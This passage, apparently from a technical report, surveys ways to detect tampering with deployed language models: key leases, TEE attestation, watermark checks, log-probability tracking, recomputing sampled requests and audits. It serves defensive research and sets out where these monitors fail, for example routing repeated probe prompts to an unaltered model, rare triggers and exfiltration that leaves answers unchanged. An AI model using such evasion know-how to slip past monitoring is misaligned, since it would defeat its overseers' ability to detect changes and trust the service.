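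The host can reduce this loss by renewing its 24-hour lease every hour, so that at least 23 hours remain when the cable breaks. Hourly renewal also limits the exposure time to an hour while the connection works. But someone can still alter the host just after a renewal and then unplug the cable. Even if the verifier withdraws trust when the silence window ends, the model can keep serving people inside the hospital until the lease expires.

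A grace period lets a host continue for a limited time after a missed renewal. Sirraya Labs' *Lease Cap*, a specification for access permissions in general, includes such a period to allow for network failures. The table shows what different terms would mean for the hospital, assuming the software obeys the lease and the host doesn't restart.

| Terms | Service lost in a three-day outage | Longest use after tampering and unplugging the cable |
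|---|---|---|
| 24-hour lease, renewed daily | 48 to 72 hours | 24 hours |
| 24-hour lease, renewed hourly | 48 to 49 hours | 24 hours |
| 24-hour lease, renewed hourly, with 48 hours' grace | Up to 1 hour | 72 hours |
| Seven-day lease, renewed hourly | None | Seven days |

The two columns conflict because the verifier cannot distinguish a broken cable from one that someone has unplugged. For a hospital, I expect the third arrangement to be acceptable only with a tested fallback, because a longer outage is possible.

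A restart during the outage is worse, because it clears the decrypted weights from memory. The host then needs the key again but can't reach the key manager, so it can't decrypt the weights even if its lease has 20 hours left. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* tells operators to plan for both reboots and key-manager outages. The hospital should plan for both happening together, because a power failure can easily cause both.

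A key manager inside the hospital would avoid most of this trouble. The hosts could renew with it every hour during the outage, while the key manager renewed its authority with the developer every 30 days. The service would survive the broken cable and any restarts. But if the developer wanted to withdraw the model, a disconnected key manager could keep it running for up to 30 days.

### Why the weights outlast the key

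Withdrawing the key doesn't erase the weights, because the host needs the key only to decrypt the file. The decrypted weights stay in memory until the serving software overwrites them or someone restarts the machine, and the developer can't do either from outside.

The lease therefore works only if the serving software enforces the expiry time, and an intruder who has altered that software since launch could stop it from doing so. The hospital's administrators may also be able to set the machine's clock back or pause the virtual machine, so the software needs a source of time that they can't change. An intact TEE still prevents them from copying the weights elsewhere, and the host must obtain the key again to run the model after a restart.

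### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves it meets them, as Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes. The program that will run the model requests a single-use challenge. Evidence from the processor, and from the GPU if the developer requires it, ties that challenge to a measurement of the program and to a temporary key. The service holding the decryption key checks the evidence and encrypts its reply so that only that program can read it. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

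OPAQUE says it carried out this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is useful evidence that the protocol can work with real TEEs. It is weaker evidence that the protocol would work in a hospital's data centre, where the owner might be the opponent and the network might fail for three days. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software development kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. That suggests the build is reproducible, but it doesn't test the protocol's security.

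The standard's 91 public test cases use made-up certificates to check whether software follows the protocol's rules, but they leave out the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. Software that accepted a forged GPU report could therefore pass all 91. The public demonstration is also limited, because it runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. A developer would have to test the actual machine before sending it any weights.

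A machine can pass a hardware test even if someone has extracted its signing key. TEE makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. That exclusion matters more here than in a guarded cloud data center, because the hospital owns the building and its staff can open the server without being questioned.

### Models on users' own devices

Phones are harder to supervise, because there are millions of them and they often lose their connection. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, put the check on the device itself. They wanted to stop a reseller from replacing the manufacturer's model with another one. Their method works as follows:

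1. Before the device is sold, the manufacturer slightly adjusts the model's weights so that each layer contains a hidden pattern, called a watermark. The pattern averages 20 bits per layer and appears in the layer's output when it receives certain secret inputs.
2. As the model runs, a timer inside the TEE requests a check, by default after every 100 tokens.
3. The TEE chooses several layers at random, and the ordinary system copies them into protected memory.
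4. The TEE runs the secret inputs through those layers and looks for the pattern. If a layer fails, the device resets. If the TEE receives no response in time, the hypervisor stops the model.

The researchers tested six models with 1 billion to 15 billion parameters. Every watermarked model passed the check, and every model without the watermark failed. They also retrained four of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, and those four layers failed.

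Since each round covers only a few layers, an alteration may escape for a while. If a model has M layers, an intruder alters t of them and the TEE checks k in each of r rounds, the chance of missing them all is:

((M − t choose k) / (M choose k))^r

Here "M choose k" is the number of ways to select k layers from M. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the TEE checks four per round. If an intruder has altered four layers, one round misses all four 61% of the time, but ten rounds in a 1,000-token conversation miss them 0.7% of the time.

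The same formula gives a 31% chance of missing a single altered layer in ten rounds. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 3,900 tokens. This matters because the rank-one edit described earlier alters only one table in one layer. The formula also assumes that an altered layer always fails its check, but a very narrow edit might leave the 20-bit pattern intact. Zhang and colleagues tested retrained layers, not narrow edits.

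On an eight-core Arm processor running Android 13, the checks increased the time per token by 8.3% or 9.3% on average, depending on how compactly the device stored the weights, and raised energy use by about 7%. Running the whole model inside the TEE made each token take roughly six to seven times as long. The watermark changed average accuracy by less than 0.2%.

These results assume that the TEE is intact and that the operating system correctly reports which memory the model uses. Those assumptions are reasonable when the attacker is a reseller with limited access, but not when it is an owner who controls the phone's operating system. The watermark also identifies only the model, so an altered output filter in a separate program would pass the check. Because the phone checks itself, the method works without a connection, but the manufacturer doesn't learn of a failed check unless the phone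 later reports it.

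## Checking a server by its outputs

A customer of a managed model endpoint usually can't measure the software behind it, but can check its outputs. The customer records the answers to a set of test prompts, sends the same prompts again at intervals, much as a host sends heartbeats, and looks for changes in the answers.

The recorded answers are a behavioural baseline, which describes how the service responds rather than what the host should contain. It is less reliable than a software baseline because unaltered software can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, which looks like tampering, and altered software can give the expected answer to every test. For example, ordinary questions would not expose the filter library that approves everything, however many were asked. Only a prompt whose answer the filter should block would expose it.

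A test prompt can reveal tampering only if it reaches an altered machine. If a load balancer assigns requests at random across 1,000 hosts and an intruder has altered one of them, each test prompt has a 0.1% chance of reaching that host, and 1,000 prompts have a 63% chance of reaching it at least once. The operator can avoid this problem by testing each host directly, but an outside customer usually can't.

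### Why identical servers give different answers

An inference engine normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities that the model calculates. A tester can often remove this random choice by requesting greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, but the answers may still vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one engine gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs with greedy decoding.

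The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem. The order in which they add numbers depends on the GPU model, the software version and how many other users' requests they are processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the engine chooses, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

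An exact comparison therefore fails even between honest servers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several providers of two open-weight models and ran the same models themselves. Under greedy decoding, the providers' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own runs.

An operator can remove much of this variation. Karvonen and colleagues describe GPU routines that add numbers in the same order however many requests arrive together, which gives identical results as long as the hardware and software stay the same. In *LLM-42* (2026), the engine instead periodically recalculates a fixed-size block of recent tokens in a consistent order and corrects any that differ. But a fleet with two GPU models could still give two sets of answers, and an outside tester can't make a provider adopt either method, so most testers have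 to use statistics.

### Comparing the text of answers

Cai and colleagues studied the case where a provider secretly replaces the advertised model with a cheaper one. The substitute might be a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. The tests in this group require only the text of the service's answers and some answers from the genuine model for comparison.

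Most of these tests could not detect quantization. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version of four models distinguished the original from its 8-bit copy with 48.7% to 51.7% accuracy, no better than chance. Standard benchmarks were also little help, since the original Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a test of general knowledge and an 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. Asking the models to identify themselves revealed their family and developer, but produced reliable details of their size or quantization less than 5% of the time.

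A more careful method, called model equality testing, compares two collections of answers. If answers from different collections are less alike than answers from the same collection, the models probably differ. The tester estimates how large a difference in similarity chance alone could produce by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the collections and redoing the calculation.

Cai and colleagues applied this method to 50-token answers to 25 prompts. On smaller models it detected quantization less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantized copy. It worked better on larger models until the researchers mixed in genuine answers. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized copy, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its preset false-alarm rate. One altered host in a fleet of 1,000 supplies 0.1% of the answers, so this test would have almost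 no chance of detecting it from outside.

### Comparing token probabilities

A server's output text shows little of what the model calculated. If a change lowers the probability of the most likely token from 62% to 58%, greedy decoding still produces the same token. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which would reveal the change.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a very cheap test on this. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and repeats this several times to average out the rounding noise. Later the tester does the same again and calculates

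S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two rounds, and n is the number of tokens observed. Shuffling the results between the rounds shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

The researchers tried this method on 290 versions of five models with up to 8 billion parameters, altered by retraining, removing weights or adding random noise. The test gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a test based on exam questions and 67.0% for model equality testing. The margin over the exam test is within the statistical uncertainty, but this method is far cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the exam and $146 for model equality testing. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, the usual way of making adapters.

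Chauvin and colleagues ran the closest existing equivalent to a behavioural heartbeat. They checked the outputs of 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found dozens of probable changes. The method can't show whether a change came from an attack, new GPUs or a routine update. It could also expose an altered system prompt. The researchers note that the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt three times in 2025, and that the company blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

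The tester doesn't need a copy of the model, because the method compares the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. As with a software baseline, the first recording has to come from an unaltered service. The service also has to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so.

Cai and colleagues compared a server's log probabilities with those from a trusted copy of the model, which requires access to the weights. They judged this the strongest of the software tests but not accurate enough, partly because the values shifted between NVIDIA's H100 and A100 GPUs. A dishonest provider could also stop returning the values.

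*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect model changes from text output alone. The tester searches for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost tied. These near-ties make exact comparison unreliable, but they are useful here because a slight change in the model noticeably changes how often each token appears. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives and ran on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

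Both of these methods repeat the same prompts, which is a serious weakness against a deliberate attacker. An intruder who noticed the letter "x" arriving every hour could send that request to an unaltered model and everything else to the altered one. The tester can use new prompts each time, but then has no recorded answers to compare against and needs a genuine copy of the model to generate reference answers.

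### Recomputing a sample of requests

An operator has that copy, and can check real customers' requests instead of test prompts. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed such a system to catch an intruder who controls an inference server and smuggles out the weights by hiding them in the wording of ordinary answers. It works as follows:

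1. A separate server, which passes messages between customers and the inference server, logs each prompt, its answer and the seed, the number that determines the engine's random choices.
2. A trusted verification server picks logged requests at random and runs the genuine model on the prompt and answer together.
3. At each position, it calculates which token the genuine model would have chosen with that seed, and how far the logged token is from that choice.
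4. Staff investigate any large discrepancies.

The verification server predicts each token from the logged text before it instead of generating a new answer, so one rounding difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. This is also several times faster than generating the answer, because the GPU can process all the positions at once.

Honest machines produce nearly identical outputs when the seed is fixed. Karvonen and colleagues, who developed the scoring method in parallel, found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly. They could detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed, a compressed cache of intermediate results, or a small increase in the randomness setting. The increase in randomness was harder to detect in a larger model when the honest examples came from two types of GPU, because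 the normal variation was wider.

The same check would also help detect accidental faults. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that prevented the engine from choosing the most likely tokens. It went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

Rinberg and colleagues ran unaltered models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters and calculated how much information any intruder could hide in tokens that the verifier would accept. They did not test a list of modifications. For the largest model, the limit was under 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days.

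The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate is per token, a 500-token answer would contain five false flags on average at the higher rate, while one answer in 20 would contain a false flag at the lower rate. An operator would have to measure the rate on its own traffic before deciding how many staff it needs.

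The design also assumes that the verification server is honest, that nobody can alter the log or predict which requests the server will check, and that the intruder can send data out only through the answers. An ordinary network connection to an outside address would break the last assumption.

Recomputing the model's tokens also wouldn't expose the altered filter library. The library lets through answers that the genuine model wrote, so every token matches. The verification server has to run the original filter on those answers as well.

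### Audits that keep the weights secret

A customer can't recompute answers from a model whose weights are secret, so *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has the provider recompute them and prove the result. The auditor needs only the same access as a customer, but the provider has to cooperate.

The provider publishes a hash that commits it to a particular model. With each answer, it sends another hash that commits it to the scores the engine used to choose tokens. The auditor sends prompts that look like any customer's, and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer. The provider then recalculates the scores at full precision and proves how far they differ from the committed ones, without revealing the weights.

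Guo and colleagues tested two kinds of cheating. One replaced 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit in four models, and the other replaced a model with a smaller one from the same family, such as Llama 3 70B with Llama 3 8B. A single audit detected 1.3% to 10.3% of the 8-bit answers and 42% to 99% of the answers from smaller models.

Even a 1% detection rate is useful if the auditor repeats the test. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and an audit detects 1% of those, each audit has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 3,000 audits succeeds is

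1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.01)^3000 ≈ 95%

To avoid accusing honest providers, Guo and colleagues suggest running 3,000 audits a day and tolerating up to three flagged answers. A provider cheating at this rate would then fail on about one day in three, and would be very unlikely to go a month without failing. Recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long to generate as the original answer, but the provider would need very few.

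The scheme works much better against a provider that cheats to save money than against an intruder, because cheating on a few requests would save the provider very little. If an intruder alters one host in 1,000, only 0.1% of requests are affected, and at the same 1% detection rate the 3,000 daily audits would flag about one altered answer a month. The researchers' upper estimate for false positives, one in 100,000 audits, would also produce about one a month, so the auditor couldn't tell real tampering from a false alarm. That estimate comes from a statistical model of rare events, because the researchers tested too few requests to measure the rate directly.

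The paper presents the method as working without trusted hardware, but the prototype produced its proofs inside Intel's TDX. A purely mathematical proof would avoid that dependence, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

Cai and colleagues concluded that running the whole model in a TEE was the most robust defence against substitution. In their test on an H100, the TEE increased the delay before the first token by 9% with one request at a time and by 16% with 64 at a time. They used a small model, but they measured a delay that NVIDIA's own results left out.

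### A change that acts on one prompt in a million

Suppose an intruder alters the engine on all 1,000 hosts so that it recommends an unsafe software component, but only when a prompt mentions a particular company. One prompt in a million does. If p is the share of prompts that trigger the change, the chance that at least one of n random test prompts triggers it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one prompt in a million triggers the bad recommendation, 1,000 random prompts have about a 0.1% chance of triggering it at least once. A tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance, or about eight years of testing at 1,000 a day. The tester would also have to recognise the bad recommendation when it appeared. If the trigger were a long random password instead of a company's name, random testing would practically never find it.

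Recomputing real requests works better here because it samples what customers ask. The fleet answers 172.8 million requests a day, so the change would affect about 173 of them. If the operator recomputes 1% of the day's requests, the sample has an 82% chance of including at least one altered answer. That advantage disappears if the intruder is the only person who uses the trigger, because a single use has just a 1% chance of being in the sample.

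The table compares this change with two others made across the whole fleet.

| Modification | Chance that 1,000 random test prompts trigger it | Chance that a 1% sample of one day's requests includes an altered answer |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model answers every request | 100% | 100% |
| The engine changes one answer in a million | 0.1% | 82% |
| A library copies every prompt to an outside address | 100% | 0%, because no answer changes |

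If a server runs a smaller model in place of the genuine one, the tester only has to collect enough answers to distinguish the two. But if the server has been changed to send an intruder a copy of every prompt, including test prompts, the customer still gets exactly the answer that an unaltered server would have given, so no number of test prompts or recomputed answers can reveal the change. A hash of the loaded library could reveal it, and so could a record of the host's network connections.

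### Measuring power instead of answers

On very small devices, a tester can look for changes in the calculation even when the answer stays the same. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak measured the electricity used by a microcontroller, a tiny computer found in sensors and wearable devices. They recorded 500 runs of the unaltered model on one fixed input, filtered out most of the noise, and used the results as a baseline to compare with a few later runs.

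The tester needs physical access to the device's power supply and a period when the model is known to be clean, but doesn't need the weights or the owner's help. Paul and Zuzak tested the method on four small models that do tasks such as recognising spoken keywords. They altered the models by adding a backdoor that responds to a hidden trigger, by retraining the last layer on wrong labels, or by changing four parameters. With five runs per check, the method detected every alteration and raised no false alarms. It didn't need the triggers to detect the backdoors, because the retraining that added them had changed the models' parameters and therefore their power use on any input.

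With only three runs, the method missed most of the four-parameter changes and misclassified many clean models. The paper gives the number of test cases as 1,600 in one place and 3,200 in another, though it reports no errors in either place.

Each device needs its own baseline, and a failing component or a change in temperature can look like tampering. Paul and Zuzak say that cloud customers can't use the method today because they have no access to power measurements. Even with that access, the method would probably be much harder to use on a GPU server, which processes many customers' requests at once, than on a microcontroller that runs one small program.
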